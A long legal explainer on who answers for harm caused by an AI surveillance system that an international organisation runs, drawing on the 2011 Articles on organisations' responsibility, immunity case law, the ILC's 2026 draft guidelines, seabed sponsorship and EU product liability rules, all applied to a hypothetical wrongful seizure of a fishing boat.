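Article 62 also makes a state responsible if it has led the injured party to rely on it. The Commission's example is the dispute over Westland's helicopter contract with the four-state arms manufacturer, in which arbitrators found in 1991 that outsiders had reason to trust the organisation to meet its commitments because of "the constant support of the member States". A small membership may strengthen a claim of reliance, but there is no presumption that outsiders can rely on the members.

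Only the states that made the promise or encouraged the reliance are responsible. The Commission presumed that their responsibility is subsidiary, because these cases are exceptional and a state that agrees to answer for an organisation probably intends to be a backup. A claimant can rebut the presumption by showing that the state agreed to more.

The Institute of International Law recommended that organisations state in their rules and contracts who will pay, and that courts take any failure to do so into account when considering the members' liability. This would help a bank or a helicopter company, which can read the terms and ask for a guarantee. The fishing crew had no such chance, because it had no dealings with the joint body until the patrol arrived.

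### When the organisation answers for its members

An organisation can also be responsible for its members' acts. Articles 14 to 16 apply much the same rules on assistance, direction and coercion to an organisation that is involved in a state's wrongful act. In 2009, for example, the UN's chief lawyer advised that the peacekeeping mission helping the Congolese army had to withdraw from the operation completely if it had "reason to believe" that army units were breaking humanitarian or human rights law and its protests had not stopped them.

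Under Article 17, an organisation may not use its members to avoid its own obligations. If it issues a binding decision that requires them to do what it may not do itself, it is responsible as soon as it adopts the decision. The Commission chose this early point because members normally comply, and a potential victim should not have to wait for the harm. If the organisation only authorises the act, it is responsible when a member commits the act because of the authorisation. The organisation's intention matters here too. Authorising an act does not make the organisation responsible for everything a member then does. In 1996 the UN told Rwanda that it was not responsible for the conduct of Opération Turquoise, which the Security Council had authorised but which remained under national command.

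In version 1, Article 17 could make the body responsible for ordering B's patrol to do what the body itself was forbidden to do, even if a court attributed the seizure to B alone. But the claim would still be against a body with only 200,000 euros.

These rules fit organisations and their members better than looser partnerships. Boisson de Chazournes (2014), in *Responsibility of International Organizations in Financial Partnerships*, considered Article 17 the only novelty compared with the 2001 Articles. She argued that non-binding memoranda between organisations can still show what each partner expected of the others, which helps determine who is responsible. Partners in an AI project could use such memoranda to record who tests updates and who can stop the system.

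### Equivalent protection

The European Court of Human Rights has developed its own approach to cases in which states act on an organisation's orders. In the 1990s Ireland impounded an aircraft that a Turkish company, Bosphorus, had leased from the Yugoslav national airline. European Community rules implementing UN sanctions against Yugoslavia required the seizure. The company complained to the court that Ireland had violated its property rights.

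In its 2005 judgment, the court accepted that states may transfer powers to an organisation that is itself outside the European Convention on Human Rights, but held that a state remains responsible for its own officials' actions, even those required by international law. Otherwise, states could escape their Convention obligations by transferring powers.

The judges reconciled these principles by adopting a presumption. A state that merely carries out its obligations as a member of an organisation is presumed to comply with the Convention if the organisation protects human rights in a way at least "equivalent" to the Convention. Equivalent means comparable, not necessarily identical, and applies to both the rights and the means of enforcing them. A claimant can rebut the presumption by showing that protection in the particular case was "manifestly deficient". The presumption does not apply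 if the state had a choice about how to act.

Ireland won unanimously because it had no discretion and the Community had a court that protected fundamental rights. But six judges objected in a separate opinion that their colleagues had reviewed the Community's system in the abstract, although individuals had only limited access to its court. They also thought "manifestly deficient" was a relatively low standard. Another judge, Georg Ress, thought the presumption unnecessary and possibly dangerous.

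A small treaty body that runs an AI system would qualify much less easily. If its members judge all complaints themselves and no outside tribunal can review their decisions, the protection is hard to call equivalent. B could not then excuse the seizure merely by showing that the body had ordered it.

### Should members have to pay?

The Institute's lawyers opposed a general rule of member liability because they wanted organisations to be credible and independent, and states to keep founding new ones. A government that may have to pay for an organisation's mistakes has good reason to supervise every decision. It would press its nationals on the staff for information and demand a veto, and it might refuse to join. Boisson de Chazournes recorded a similar objection from the World Bank, which warned that the rule on assistance between organisations could have a "chilling effect" on its lending.

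On the other hand, members who never have to pay can put a dangerous activity into a body with little money and keep the benefits. They may do this without planning to, by voting for small budgets and not asking what would happen after an accident. The Tin Council's members might have acted on their misgivings sooner if they had expected to cover its losses, although fear of liability might also have made them withdraw.

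Lord Templeman told the creditors that traders who deal with a company without asking its shareholders for guarantees do so at their peril. That is a reasonable answer to a bank but a poor one to the fishing crew, who took no such risk and could not have asked for a guarantee. Yet the Institute of International Law treated contract claims and other claims alike, except where an organisation's own rules distinguish them. A rule that protected members against lenders but not against people injured by accident would meet much of the objection about credibility, though it would still encourage members to supervise more closely.

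Another compromise is to divide the debt. Suppose A pays 50 per cent of the body's budget, B 30 per cent and C 20 per cent. If they split the missing 800,000 euros in the same proportions, they would owe 400,000, 240,000 and 160,000. C would know in advance the most it could owe, but if it refused to pay, the crew would lose 160,000. Under joint and several liability, the crew could collect everything from A, and A would have to recover C's share. States can choose either arrangement in a treaty, and some have done so.

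### Groups with no legal person

American cases on decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) show what can happen to members who do not create a separate legal person. A DAO is a group whose members hold digital tokens and use them to vote on the software and money they share. Many DAOs have never registered as companies.

Lido DAO runs a service that pools customers' cryptocurrency to help validate transactions on the Ethereum network, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Samuels, who had bought Lido's tokens, sued Lido in 2023, alleging that it should have registered them with the US securities regulator. He also sued four investment firms that held tokens, arguing that they were partners in Lido. Under California law, people who run a business together for profit can form a partnership without intending to, and general partners are personally liable for its debts.

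In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria let the case continue against Lido and all but one of the investors. Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024) explains that he relied mainly on the allegation that the remaining investors had "meaningfully participated" in Lido's governance. A year earlier, another federal judge in California had ruled similarly about bZx DAO, later called Ooki DAO, according to Patton Sullivan Brodehl's *The “DAO Jungle” Chronicles*.

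Judge Chhabria ruled only that Samuels's allegations, if true, described a partnership, and DL News pointed out that the evidence might still show otherwise. Miles Jennings, a lawyer for one of the investors Samuels had sued, warned that merely posting in a DAO's online forum could now make someone liable, which goes well beyond the ruling.

Lido had no partnership agreement and nobody with authority to speak for it in court. *Appoint Entity to Respond to Pending Class Action Litigation Against Lido DAO*, a proposal on Lido's forum, called for token holders to fund a Delaware company that would appear as "Lido DAO" and argue that Lido was not a partnership or any other legal entity. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, a commentator's post on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that DAOs instead form a proper legal entity that would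 protect their investors.

The Tin Council's creditors made a similar argument when they called the Council a mere trading name. They failed because of the 1972 order. Lord Templeman accepted that without it, English courts might have treated the Council as an unincorporated association. Voting has nearly opposite effects in the two settings. It helped keep the investors as defendants in the Lido case, whereas Articles 58 and 59 protect a state that votes under an organisation's rules.

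California's partnership law covers businesses run for profit, so it would not apply to three governments chasing smugglers. But it suggests why states and firms that run an AI system together might prefer to create a separate legal person, even if they care little about its independence.

### The missing 800,000 euros

Suppose the joint body in version 1 admits responsibility and pays the crew all 200,000 euros it has. C owes nothing more, because it voted under the body's rules, promised the crew nothing and was not trying to escape an obligation. But suppose C had assured D, the crew's home state, that it would stand behind the body, and D had relied on this when it allowed patrols near its fishing grounds. D could then invoke Article 62 against C once the body had run out of money.

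A supplied the officers in the control room. If it did so under the body's rules, Articles 58 and 59 do not make it responsible. But A's navy might also have sent the system radar data under a private arrangement with F that the rules did not provide for. To hold A responsible for that assistance, the crew would have to show that A knew the circumstances of the wrongful act, even though nobody could have predicted that the system would misidentify this boat.

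If responsibility required foreseeing the particular seizure, a state could almost never be responsible for assisting an unpredictable system. It makes more sense to ask whether A knew of a pattern. Suppose A's analysts had found that 30 of the last 200 boats the system flagged were innocent, and A kept sending the data. The UN's advice on Congo supports treating this as knowledge, since the mission had to stop helping once it had reason to believe that violations were continuing, even if it could not identify the next victim. A could still reply that it intended to catch smugglers, not to help anyone seize fishing boats, and it would probably win if a court required the intention described in the Commission's commentary. Timing would also help A, because F had updated the model only a week earlier. If A's analysts first learned of the fault from this crew's case, only later crews could use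 that knowledge against A.

The system's unpredictability helps B less if B moved seizures to the joint body to avoid its duty to review the evidence. Under Article 61, the relevant intention is to avoid the obligation. B meant the system to order seizures without a review, and it did, whichever boat it chose. If the obligation was to avoid mistaken seizures, B could argue that the mistake was unintended. The crew's lawyers should therefore choose carefully which obligation to rely on. The crew's claim against B for the nine days they spent in its cells does not depend on B's membership in the joint body.

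Making F a member of the body would not bring F under the 2011 Articles, because the Commission left out the responsibility of members that are neither states nor international organisations.

If these claims fail, the crew can ask the body to seek more money from its members under Article 40, and A, B and C would decide whether to provide it. The Institute of International Law recommended a stronger rule for an organisation that closes. If its treaty does not provide for unpaid debts, its members should normally be treated as having accepted them, in proportion to their contributions. A, B and C could avoid this rule by never formally closing the body. When the last tin treaty expired in 1989, the Tin Council still existed, as Mallory noted, but it had no funds, employees or responsibilities.

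## Why can people harmed by an international organisation so rarely sue it?

Suppose the joint body in version 1 refuses to pay the crew even the 200,000 euros it has. If its headquarters are in A, the crew's lawyers might sue it there, but a judge would probably dismiss the case without considering who misidentified the boat, because the body would have immunity. Immunity protects an organisation from lawsuits in national courts and stops creditors from seizing its property.

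### Where immunity comes from

The treaty that founded the League of Nations protected its officials and property but did not stop anyone from suing the League itself. According to *Third report on the settlement of disputes* (Reinisch, 2025), the Swiss government did not agree until 1926 that, in principle, nobody could sue the League in Swiss courts without its consent. August Reinisch, a law professor in Vienna, wrote the report as the International Law Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, the member who prepares its drafts.

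Article 105 of the UN Charter gives the UN the privileges and immunities it needs to fulfil its purposes, which lawyers call functional immunity. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations goes much further, giving the UN "immunity from every form of legal process" unless it expressly waives that immunity in a particular case. Lawyers have largely read these words as absolute. A parallel convention covers specialised agencies such as the WHO, and states have used similar wording for many other organisations. Reinisch found that waivers are extremely rare.

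States have treated development banks differently. People can sue the World Bank in a member country where it has an office or has issued securities, although its members cannot sue it and nobody can seize its assets before a final judgment. Investors would probably be wary of lending to a bank they could not take to court.

The main argument for immunity is that no single state should control an organisation through its courts. UN lawyers made this argument in a 1980 brief to an American court in a case against the Organization of American States. An organisation's members agree in its treaty how much influence each will have. If the state that hosts the headquarters could control the organisation through its courts, it would have more influence than the other members had accepted. In version 1, without immunity, a judge in A could order changes to the surveillance system or freeze the body's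 bank account without the agreement of B or C.

This is a good reason to keep A's courts from supervising the system, but a weaker one for keeping them from deciding whether the body owes money to a fishing crew. Reinisch acknowledged that national courts may be well suited to contract and injury claims, but recommended respecting immunity. He wanted organisations to offer claimants another route instead.

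Lawyers disagree about whether an organisation has immunity where no treaty or national law grants it. This could help the crew, because their home state, D, never joined the joint body's treaty. Even if D has to accept that the body is a legal person, that alone would not require D's courts to dismiss claims against it. They might hear the case and award the full 1,000,000 euros. But the body may own nothing in D, and A's courts would probably refuse to enforce the judgment against property that A has promised to protect.

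### Immunity does not cancel the debt

The International Court of Justice distinguished immunity from responsibility in a 1999 advisory opinion. Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer, reported to the UN on the independence of judges. After he criticised the Malaysian courts in a magazine interview, several companies sued him there for defamation. The Court held that he was immune because he had spoken in the course of his UN work.

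They added that the UN might still have to bear responsibility for damage its agents caused, but that national courts could not decide such claims. The UN had to settle them through the procedures that the 1946 Convention requires it to provide.

Immunity therefore limits where a victim can bring her claim but does not remove the claim itself. That helps her only if the organisation has set up its own procedure for hearing claims.

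### Section 29

Section 29 of the 1946 Convention requires the UN to "make provisions for appropriate modes of settlement" of contract disputes and other disputes "of a private law character". It requires the same for disputes involving officials who are immune because of their position, if the UN has not waived their immunity.

The UN gives people who have a contract with it fairly good ways to pursue claims. Its suppliers can usually go to arbitration, in which the parties choose private judges and agree to accept their decision, and its staff can go to special tribunals. In 1954 the International Court of Justice said that leaving staff without any judicial remedy would hardly be consistent with the Charter's aim of promoting justice.

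Outsiders have fared much worse. The UN's model agreement with countries that host peacekeeping missions provides for a standing claims commission of three members. The Secretary-General appoints one, the host state appoints another, and they choose the chair together. Reinisch reported that no mission has ever had one of these commissions. The UN has cited the difficulty of identifying the host government in some countries. Critics suspect that it wanted to keep control over how much it paid.

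Missions have local claims review boards instead. Their members are all UN staff, and the boards do not publish their recommendations. Since 1998, claimants have had six months to file and can receive at most 50,000 dollars. If the joint body adopted a similar limit of 50,000 euros a person, five crew members who had each lost 200,000 euros could recover at most a quarter of their losses.

The African Union copied the UN's plan for claims commissions and, like the UN, does not seem to have set one up. NATO follows the principle that costs "lie where they fall", so each state pays for damage its own personnel cause. This is simple to apply when a soldier crashes a truck, but it would be harder with NATO's surveillance drones, where one state's analyst may rely on another state's data.

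Governments can also negotiate for their citizens. Between 1965 and 1967 Belgium, Switzerland, Greece, Luxembourg and Italy obtained compensation from the UN for nationals harmed by its operation in the Congo. D could do the same for the fishing crew, but the crew cannot force it to, and such negotiations are uncommon.

### Cholera in Haiti

Cholera broke out in Haiti in October 2010 and killed about 10,000 people. Scientific studies linked the outbreak to a camp of UN peacekeepers. Victims asked the UN for compensation, arguing that it had negligently failed to prevent the disease from spreading.

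In February 2013 the UN's chief lawyer, Patricia O'Brien, replied that the claims were "not receivable" under section 29 because considering them would involve "a review of political and policy matters". The UN thus decided that the claims were not of a private law character, and it offered the victims no tribunal in which to challenge that decision.

The UN has long distinguished private claims from complaints about how it carries out its constitutional functions, such as Security Council decisions. Reinisch described its reading in the Haiti case as "very broad" and proposed classifying claims by what the claimant wants. Under this test, a claim that seeks to stop an organisation from carrying out its functions is not private, but a claim for compensation for injury or damaged property may be, even if the harm occurred during official work. The drafters of the model peacekeeping agreement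 intended claims commissions to handle such compensation claims.

Reinisch's approach would help the fishing crew. The joint body could argue that setting the system's threshold for ordering a seizure is a policy decision, and his test would support that argument if the crew demanded a different threshold. But the crew is claiming 1,000,000 euros for lost income and nine days in detention, which is an ordinary injury claim.

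The cholera victims also sued in New York. They argued that the UN had lost its immunity by failing to comply with section 29, but a federal appeals court rejected this in 2016 and upheld the immunity. That December, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised to Haitians and announced a plan costing about 400 million dollars to fight cholera and support the people most affected. The plan depended on voluntary contributions, and governments gave only a small fraction of the money. Because the UN did not accept legal liability, victims could not demand a particular sum or ask anyone to review the amount they received.

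### Reasonable alternative means

Human rights law has provided the main way around immunity. Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy worked at the European Space Agency's centre in Darmstadt, Germany, although outside firms employed them. When their work there ended, they sued the Agency in Germany, claiming they had become its employees. The German courts dismissed the case because the Agency was immune. The two men complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had denied them access to a court.

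Waite and Kennedy lost in 1999, but the judgment helped later claimants. The judges accepted that a state may grant an organisation immunity so that it can work independently, if the restriction on claimants is proportionate. An important factor is whether claimants have "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights. Waite and Kennedy could have gone to the Agency's appeals board or sought damages from the firms that had hired them out.

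Some national courts have refused immunity where they found the alternative to a lawsuit inadequate. In *Siedler v. Western European Union*, a Brussels court denied a defence organisation immunity in 2003 because of flaws in its internal appeals commission. The commission held no public hearings and did not have to publish its decisions, and staff could not object to a particular member hearing their case. A council of governments appointed the members for only two years, which the court thought tied them too closely to the organisation. Belgium's highest court upheld the ruling in 2009. Austria's Constitutional Court reached a similar conclusion about immunity in 2022 because OPEC's staff had no adequate procedure for employment disputes. In January 2024 a Paris appeal court rejected the European Space Agency's immunity in another case.

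Other courts have been more lenient towards organisations. A different Brussels court thought a company could reasonably be expected to rely on an ombudsman or on Belgium's representative at the European Space Agency, although neither could give it a judgment. In 2008 an English court refused to make UNESCO's immunity depend on whether the claimant had an alternative to suing. Reinisch concluded that national courts generally do not examine such alternatives closely, and that most uphold immunity even when an organisation has provided none.

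The relatives of the men killed at Srebrenica had no alternative to suing the UN in a national court, but their claim failed in the Dutch Supreme Court in 2012. The judges doubted that the Waite and Kennedy test covered the UN, particularly when it was acting under the Security Council's powers to deal with threats to peace. They also relied on the rule that obligations under the UN Charter prevail over those under other treaties. The same court later held the Netherlands liable for a small share of the relatives' losses.

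In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights rejected the relatives' complaint against the Netherlands, holding that immunity does not violate the right of access to a court merely because the claimant has no other remedy. The judges worried that without immunity, national courts could interfere with the UN's most important peacekeeping work.

The fishing crew would have a better argument than the Srebrenica relatives. A small treaty body with three members cannot rely on the priority of the UN Charter, and the Security Council did not authorise its patrols. If the European Convention on Human Rights binds A, the crew could argue that A violated it by granting immunity to a body whose members judge all complaints against themselves. Their complaint would be against A, which has money, rather than the body. However, many claimants who have overcome immunity this way were employees, and courts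 may hesitate to extend the approach to claims about security operations.

The UN Human Rights Committee, which examines complaints under a global treaty on civil and political rights, applied the same idea outside Europe in *M.L.D. v. Philippines*, a labour dispute. The Committee found that a host state may still have jurisdiction over a dispute if the organisation offers no reasonable alternative means of resolving it. The Committee's findings, called "views", do not bind states as a court judgment does, but the case strongly influenced the International Law Commission.

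### Suing over commercial activities

American courts have limited some organisations' immunity for a different reason. The International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies, lent 450 million dollars towards a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Local farmers and fishermen sued the Corporation in Washington, where it has its headquarters, saying that the plant had polluted their land and water.

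In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court ruled for the plaintiffs on immunity by seven votes to one. A 1945 US law gives international organisations the same immunity as foreign governments. When Congress passed it, foreign governments were almost completely immune, but people can now sue them over their commercial activities. The majority held that organisations' immunity had narrowed in the same way. Justice Breyer dissented, fearing that lawsuits would interfere with organisations' work.

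The villagers still did not get a trial. Under the rules for foreign governments, their case had to be based on commercial activity with a sufficient connection to the United States. A district judge found in 2020 that the case was essentially about events in India, and an appeal court agreed in 2021. In 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time.

The ruling did not affect the UN, whose immunity comes from its own treaty, and it would do little to help the fishing crew. Stopping and searching boats at sea is the work of governments, so even a court that followed the American approach would probably find the joint body immune.

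### The 2026 draft guidelines

The International Law Commission has now tried to reconcile immunity with access to justice. Gulati (2024), in *The International Law Commission's Work on the Topic of The Settlement*, thought the project timely because disputes between organisations and private persons were increasing. The Commission adopted twelve draft guidelines on first reading on 29 May 2026, according to a notice from Reinisch's university (University of Vienna, *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties*, 2026). Guidelines 9 to 12 contain the main rules on immunity and justice for private parties.

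The members disagreed about which verbs to use because each implies a different level of obligation. Fife (2026) explained the choices on behalf of the drafting committee in *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties*.

Guideline 9 is addressed to states and provides that an organisation's immunity "is to be respected". Reinisch had originally written "should be respected". Several members wanted "shall", because states that have promised immunity in a treaty must respect it. Others replied that guidelines can only contain recommendations. The members compromised on "is to be", which is stronger than "should".

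The committee also removed the word "jurisdictional", so that the guideline covers protection from property seizure as well as from lawsuits. It added that immunity protects an organisation's independent and effective functioning, borrowing from the International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion on Israel's obligations towards the UN in the occupied Palestinian territory. Some worried that a state could use this wording to deny immunity for anything it did not consider official work. Fife said the commentary would warn against that narrow reading.

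Under Guideline 10, organisations are to "endeavour" to settle their disputes with private parties. The committee rejected "shall settle" to avoid suggesting that an organisation must always reach a settlement. An organisation that negotiated seriously with the crew but could not agree on a sum would have followed this part of the guideline, but one that used its immunity to avoid discussing the claim would not have.

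Organisations also "shall make provision" for appropriate modes of settlement. This duty is stronger because the committee took it from treaty obligations such as section 29. It still only requires organisations to provide a procedure and does not guarantee that the procedure will succeed. The guideline is wider than section 29 because it is not limited to disputes of a private law character. An organisation that followed it could not dismiss victims' claims simply by calling them political, as the UN did with the Haitians.

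The last sentence of guideline 10 concerns access to justice. Members debated whether to keep it, since guideline 11 covers the same subject, and one view was that the phrase "access to justice" came mainly from European human rights practice. They kept it to stress the importance of access to justice, without requiring a court or arbitrator for every dispute.

**Guideline 11** calls for wider access to judicial settlement or "reasonable alternative means", which may include arbitration, administrative tribunals or an ombudsman. The means an organisation chooses must be effective and must not amount to arbitrariness or a denial of justice, a standard taken from *M.L.D. v. Philippines*. The committee did not intend to require organisations to waive their immunity or accept the jurisdiction of national courts.

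Under Guideline 12, courts, arbitrators and similar bodies must meet the procedural requirements of the rule of law and human rights, including due process and independent, impartial decision-makers. Some members preferred the established term "fair trial guarantees", but others thought it unsuitable for procedures outside the courts.

Mario Oyarzábal, a member of the Commission, argued in *Statement by Mr. Mario Oyarzábal on the Third Report* (2026) that a free choice of procedures usually favours the stronger party. Arbitration may be too expensive for workers or local communities, and organisations often appoint the members of their own complaints bodies. He proposed that future agreements should make immunity conditional on a proper remedy, and wanted guideline 12 to mention accessibility. In guideline 8, on choosing a procedure, the committee added a reference to "possible disparity"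 between the parties, but it kept the list in guideline 12 as Reinisch had drafted it.

The crew's case illustrates his point about cost. If arbitration cost the crew 150,000 euros and the joint body could pay only 200,000, they could gain at most 50,000, even if they won everything and the body paid at once.

The guidelines are draft recommendations. Governments discussed the Commission's work on 26 to 28 October 2026, according to the UN Sixth Committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026), and the Commission can revise the text on second reading. Until then, the guidelines are probably most useful to a national judge deciding whether an organisation's complaints procedure is a reasonable alternative to a lawsuit.

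### Logs as archives

Nobody appears to have tested how these rules apply to an AI system that an organisation runs. The first problem would be evidence. Section 4 of the 1946 Convention makes the UN's archives inviolable, along with all documents it owns or holds, wherever they are. If the joint body's treaty has a similar clause, it would very probably cover the system's logs, because a log records the organisation's work and it would be odd to protect a handwritten duty book but not its electronic version. The crew could then neither sue the body nor force it to hand over the log in a case against someone else.

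The legal status of records that F keeps is less certain. Suppose F's engineers tested the updated model before installing it and stored the results on F's own servers. If the results belong to F, they are ordinary company records. But if the contract gives the joint body ownership of all data about the system, the body could argue that the results are part of its archives even though F holds them. The founders might include such a clause to protect military secrets and unintentionally deprive the crew of their best evidence.

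B's patrol would also have a record of the order it received. That record belongs to B, and the crew could ask B's courts to order its release, although B might try to withhold it on security grounds.

An organisation can let an independent body inspect its files without opening them to everyone. Reinisch described how INTERPOL, which circulates sensitive police data among its members, created a supervisory board in 1982 to check whether it followed its own rules. The board became the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files in 2004, and in 2016 INTERPOL gave it a detailed statute that strengthened its independence and transparency. A similar commission could inspect an AI system's logs with the organisation's consent and tell the claimant what it found without revealing military details.

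### Contractors and subsidiary bodies

The 1946 Convention protects the UN, the representatives of its members, its officials and experts on missions for it, but contains no equivalent immunity for companies that work for the UN. A company such as F therefore would not share the joint body's immunity just because it had a contract with that body, unless the treaty or a national law provided otherwise. This was an assumption behind the judgment in Waite and Kennedy's case, where the court treated claims against the firms that had hired them out as one of the alternatives open to them.

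F's lawyers could still use the body's immunity indirectly, by arguing that F had only followed the body's specifications and that the documents proving this were inviolable. A court would then have to decide the case without those documents or dismiss it as unfair to F. The founders could avoid this by requiring F to keep its own copies of test results and to produce them if a court asks.

It can also be unclear whether an organisation's immunity covers its subsidiary bodies. *New Issue* (2026), a blog post on the latest issue of the journal *Questions of International Law*, lists an article on whether UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, counts as a UN organ for immunity purposes. The question had come up in a lawsuit. If A, B and C moved the surveillance system into a separate technical agency, a court might have to decide whether that agency was part of the immune body or a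 separate legal person.

### Judging an automated decision

A claims body for AI would need everything the UN's review boards lack, and some things an ordinary tribunal does not need. Its members would have to be independent of A, B, C and F, so they could not be the joint body's staff. It would have to publish its reasons. The European Court of Human Rights requires that each side be able to present its case "under conditions that do not place him at a substantial disadvantage". The crew would be at a severe disadvantage if only the joint body could read the logs.

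The claims body would also need access to the model. F updated it a week before the seizure, so the panel should be able to run both versions on the same radar data. If the old model gave a 40 per cent probability that the boat was a smuggler and the new one gave 97 per cent, the update would probably explain the mistake. One comparison might mislead, so the panel could also test both versions on, say, 1,000 recorded trips by innocent fishing boats. If the old model flagged 5 and the new one flagged 80, the panel could see that the update had made the model much worse without anyone having to explain its internal workings.

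These tests are possible only if F has kept the old model and the body has kept the data. An organisation might benefit from poor record-keeping, so a sensible rule would have the panel assume that missing records would have supported the claimant. The claims body also needs technical experts whom F does not pay and who are allowed to see secret data.

Language models cannot yet do the panel's work because they are too unreliable at identifying which agent caused a failure. If the whole system belongs to the body, however, the panel only has to decide whether the body's conduct as a whole broke a rule or triggered a duty to pay. The treaty must set the legal standard for that decision. Without one, even a panel with excellent evidence could not tell the crew whether the operator of a well-tested system owes them anything for a rare mistake.

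Finally, the decision must lead to payment. Another Belgian court refused to let an organisation use its immunity against a claimant who had won a judgment, because the organisation had provided no way to enforce that judgment. An award against the joint body would be worth at most 200,000 euros unless its members had agreed to fund it or bought insurance.

### Where the crew can go

In version 1, the crew should ask the joint body for a hearing first, because a refusal would strengthen their argument that they have no reasonable alternative. They can also ask D to negotiate for them. If a committee of the member states decides claims, as at GIGO, the crew can cite the *Siedler* judgment, where close ties between governments and decision-makers counted against the organisation.

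Meanwhile, the crew can sue F under national law and B in B's own courts for the nine days of detention. The joint body's immunity does not protect B's police or guards. Even if B's patrol seized the boat on the body's orders, a court can examine B's conduct without ordering the body to do anything.

In version 2, a company under A's law runs the system, and a company has no organisational immunity. The crew can sue it in A, ask the court to make it disclose its logs and have bailiffs seize its property if it does not pay. Its owners might claim state immunity by arguing that the company was doing government work, especially if the crew sued in another country. Courts do not usually treat a separate company as the state, but they may grant it immunity when it exercises powers that only a state has.

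Version 3 has no organisational immunity either, because it has no organisation. F and any other private owner can be sued like any company. If B operates its own agent, a suit by the crew against B in D's courts would probably fail, because states are generally immune in foreign courts when they exercise powers such as policing the sea. The crew would have to sue in B's own courts, where international law does not give B that immunity.

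## What do the 2011 Articles leave out, and how have other rules filled such gaps?

The crew's claims against the joint body and its members depend mostly on the 2011 Articles, which leave several of the crew's problems unsolved. The Articles do not cover companies or help an outsider find out which partner was in charge, and they require full reparation even from a body that cannot afford it. States have dealt with similar problems in treaties on the oceans and outer space, and the European Union has done so in its own law.

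### The authority of the Articles

The International Law Commission conceded that the 2011 Articles have less authority than the 2001 Articles, and gave several reasons why so little practice supports the later set. Claims against organisations are fairly recent, and few reach an outside court or arbitrator. Organisations and governments also tend to keep their correspondence about such claims private. Immunity stops victims from suing, which also leaves judges few chances to develop the rules.

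Mohay, Kis Kelemen and colleagues (2023), in *The Articles on the Responsibility of International Organisations*, concluded that the basic rule making an organisation responsible for its own breaches is binding beyond doubt, but that the status of the other articles is still disputed. The Commission did not mark which articles restate existing law and which are new, so a lawyer can claim some authority for any of them.

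In an October 2023 debate, governments disagreed about whether the International Law Commission's 2011 Articles reflected customary law or were largely proposals. Some wanted a convention, while others opposed one because practice was scarce or because they wanted to settle the future of the 2001 Articles first. Only Mali, the Netherlands, Russia and the United States had sent written comments. The General Assembly put the question of a convention on its agenda for 2026, and the UN Sixth Committee's *Overall Work Programme* (2025) scheduled the debate for 21 October.

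International organisations were among the draft's harshest critics, and fourteen of them complained in a joint submission about its "excessive alignment" with the rules for states. Giorgio Gaja, the Italian professor who led the drafting, had started from the 2001 Articles and departed from them only where he found a reason to. Pellet argued in *International Organizations Are Definitely Not States* (2013) that this method made the special features of organisations look like exceptions to rules designed for states.

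Pellet sat on the Commission while it drafted the Articles, and as legal adviser to the World Tourism Organization he had co-signed a letter severely criticising them. He came to think that one popular complaint, that the Commission had neglected the principle of speciality, was weaker than it sounded, since the critics never explained what rule they wanted instead. His own, more specific objection was that the Commission had copied the duty of full reparation from the 2001 Articles, although many organisations could never pay for a serious accident.

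The Articles are more flexible than these complaints suggest, because under Article 64 special rules override them. The founders of a joint AI system can therefore write their own rules on responsibility. The Commission noted that an organisation's rules do not in themselves bind non-members, so the founders could not use them to take away outsiders' rights, though they could grant outsiders additional ones.

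### Firms and the seabed precedent

The 2011 Articles would not make F responsible even if it joined the treaty body as a member. State agencies can also be members, as the broadcasting organisations that are full members of the Arab States Broadcasting Union show, so A's navy could presumably take A's place. But the Articles' definition of an international organisation excludes a body whose members are all international organisations, such as the Joint Vienna Institute, which five international organisations founded. It would also exclude a shared AI centre opened by NATO and another organisation with no states as members.

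Deep-sea mining is the closest precedent for states that entrust risky work to a firm. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company can explore the seabed beyond national jurisdiction only if a state sponsors it and the International Seabed Authority, a treaty body, gives it a contract. Nauru, a small Pacific island state, planned to sponsor a company but feared that an accident could cost more than the country could pay. At Nauru's prompting, the Authority asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, what a sponsoring state would owe.

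The judges answered unanimously in February 2011 that a sponsoring state must do its best to make its company follow the rules, by passing and enforcing suitable laws, but does not guarantee that the company will cause no damage. The state also has some duties of its own, such as taking a precautionary approach. It is liable only if it failed in one of these duties and the failure caused the damage. If it took all necessary and appropriate measures to secure the company's compliance, it is not liable for the company's violation.

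Suppose a mining company causes damage of 10 million euros, pays 4 million and goes bankrupt, and its sponsor supervised it properly. Nobody owes the remaining 6 million. The judges recognised this gap but found that the Convention did not allow them to make the sponsor pay. They suggested that the Authority consider setting up a trust fund, and drafts of its mining regulations have since included a compensation fund.

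States could copy this arrangement for AI suppliers. One state would have to sponsor F, which would mean adopting laws on testing and employing inspectors to enforce them. A levy on F's contracts would pay for the fund. If F earned 50 million euros a year from the joint system, a levy of 1 per cent would raise 500,000 euros in the first year, half of what the crew lost.

The judges also held that rich and poor states have the same general duties as sponsors, because companies might otherwise register in "sponsoring States of convenience" with lax rules. AI firms could do this more easily than mining companies, since moving a model to another country takes only a data transfer. Unless the Authority's regulations provide otherwise, states that sponsor the same company are jointly and severally liable, so a claimant would not have to work out which state's inspectors were careless.

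### Suing the maker of the model

The seabed rules concentrate on what a state owes for a company's conduct, while the EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim directly from the company. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly applies to software, including AI systems, whereas lawyers had long disputed whether the 1985 directive did. A manufacturer is liable if its product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and the defect caused damage. The claimant does not have to prove carelessness.

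Several provisions would help the crew against F:

- A manufacturer stays liable for defects that its own software updates introduce.
- If the claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses.
- A court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that it is likely.
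- If several firms are liable for the same damage, the claimant can collect all of it from any one of them.

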